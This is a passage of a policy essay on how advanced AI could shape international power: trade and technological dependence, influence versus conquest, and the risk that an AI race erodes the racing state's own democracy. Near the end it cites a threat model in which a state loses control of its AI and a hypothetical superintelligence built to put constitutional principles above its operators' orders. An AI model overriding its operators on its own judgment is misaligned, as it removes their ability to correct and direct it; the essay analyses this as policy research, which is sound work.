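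This history complicates the second step of the argument, that the United States did not use its atomic superiority to dominate the world. The bomb was of little use for governing Western Europe, but it made an American promise of protection worth having. West European governments policed and taxed their own people, and they chose a relationship in which they often deferred to Washington. The generosity in rebuilding Europe that Musk found so unusual was also a way to gain influence, though one that was much better for West Europeans than conquest.

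### Dependence on another country's AI

Trade can give a country influence that its partner did not invite. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained that a country gains power over a trading partner if the partner would find the trade much harder to replace than the country would. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than two per cent of Germany's trade. Bulgaria joined Germany's alliance in 1941 and let German troops cross its territory to attack Greece and Yugoslavia. But it refused to send soldiers to fight the Soviet Union. In 1943, after protests at home, it stopped the deportation of Jews from its pre-war territory, though it had already handed over more than 11,000 Jews from land it occupied.

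Modern networks give the state at their centre more precise tools. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) describes two. The state can watch what passes through the network, as the US Treasury did with records of international bank transfers after the attacks of September 2001. It can also cut others off, as happened to Iranian banks in 2012.

Advanced AI could provide both tools at once. A country whose tax office, hospitals and army relied on another state's AI would give that state detailed information about itself, and might stop functioning if the service ended. The supplier could also influence the advice its system gave. It would then have some of what Mann called infrastructural power in a country where it had no soldiers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend increasingly on how many advanced AI chips a country has, because the chips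 determine how many AI workers it can run. A state that controlled the supply of chips could also limit other countries' growth.

Military support already works similarly. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to accept negotiations, and resumed when Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire. Ukraine kept its claims to occupied territory, so the pressure seems to have changed Ukraine's diplomacy more than its aims.

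But countries try to escape dependence once another country has used it against them. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded by developing their own chips and training capable models with less computing power. In the autumn of 2025 China tightened its own controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. Within weeks both governments suspended some of their measures.

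A leading country that wants its technology to spread may have to give up control over it. The Trump administration has supported releasing models that anyone can download, partly so that other countries adopt American AI instead of Chinese AI, according to the Modern War Institute article. The United States cannot switch off a copy that a foreign ministry runs on its own computers, although the ministry may want the next version. Other countries would depend more on the leading country if it kept a superintelligence on its own machines and sold only access, because they would have nothing to copy and perhaps nothing nearly as good to buy elsewhere.

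### Whether influence replaces conquest

Governing capacity matters less for influence than for conquest, since the dependent country already has a government. The leading country mostly needs to know whether that government is keeping its promises. AI should help with this, because checking another country's accounts is easier than running its offices. A leading country that is invited in also avoids much of the struggle for legitimacy, because people who resent a foreign power still pay taxes to their own state.

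The same arrangement limits what the leader can demand. The leader may win a trade concession, a military base or a vote at the United Nations, but governments rarely give up their independence for aid or access to a network. A state with a superintelligence would probably most want its rivals to promise never to build their own, and they would regard that demand as a threat to their survival. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but very little power to make it do things it is determined to refuse.

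Influence also depends on someone in the other country being able to do what the outside power wants. John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson, in *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), argued that Britain in the nineteenth century preferred informal influence and turned to direct rule when that influence no longer protected its interests. In Egypt, for example, British and French officials supervised the country's finances in the 1870s on behalf of its foreign creditors. When an army officer, Ahmed Urabi, led a nationalist movement that threatened this arrangement, Britain invaded in 1882. It said it would leave soon but kept troops there until 1956.

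A power that could use AI to occupy and govern other countries cheaply would be more likely to do what Britain did. Other governments would know this, and might agree to things they would have refused the United States in 1948, when everyone knew that Washington could not afford to garrison more countries. The ability to govern other countries would therefore increase a power's influence even where the power never used it. The effect would be weakest on nuclear-armed states and strongest on states with neither a bomb nor an ally that has one.

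Such a power might also conquer for reasons that influence could not address, such as fear that a friendly government would one day fall to a hostile movement. Or it might leave others alone because it already had most of what it wanted. American restraint in Western Europe is weak evidence for the second possibility, since the United States wanted allies against the Soviet Union and needed their willing help. A state with no serious rival and an army of machines would need such help much less.

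### The danger to the racer's own democracy

The people most at risk from a government with a superintelligence might be its own citizens. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state racing for a decisive military advantage has to get past three dangers. Its rivals might attack, it might lose control of the AI, and if it avoids both, the few people who command the system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A race makes this worse because the project has to be fast and secret, leaving little room for public debate or oversight. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory would probably not preserve the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

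The bomb posed much less of this danger, because no president could use it to govern Americans. In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills blamed it for greatly expanding presidential authority and secrecy, but Congress, the courts and elections continued to work. An AI system that could do the jobs of police officers, clerks and managers would be easier to use at home than abroad, because at home the state already has the records and the legal authority.

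Katzke and Futerman accept that a superintelligence might protect a constitution if its builders made it put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, but they doubt that a race would leave time for this. Their conclusion depends on one project getting far ahead of everyone else. If several companies and branches of government had systems of similar quality, they could check one another, but then no state would be likely to get a decisive advantage abroad either.

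If they are right, a race would weaken the courts and elections that might reassure other countries about a powerful America. West European governments could bargain with Washington partly because Congress had to approve the money and the treaty, and they could appeal to Congress and to American voters.

Katzke and Futerman think that states can avoid the race because it resembles a trust dilemma in game theory. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a state's expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it does better to hold back whenever p is greater than 1/9. Inspections could raise p above 1/9.

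These numbers describe the interests of a whole country, which may differ from those of its leaders. A president or company director who expected to command the winning system might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2. Racing would then be the better choice for him whatever the rival did.
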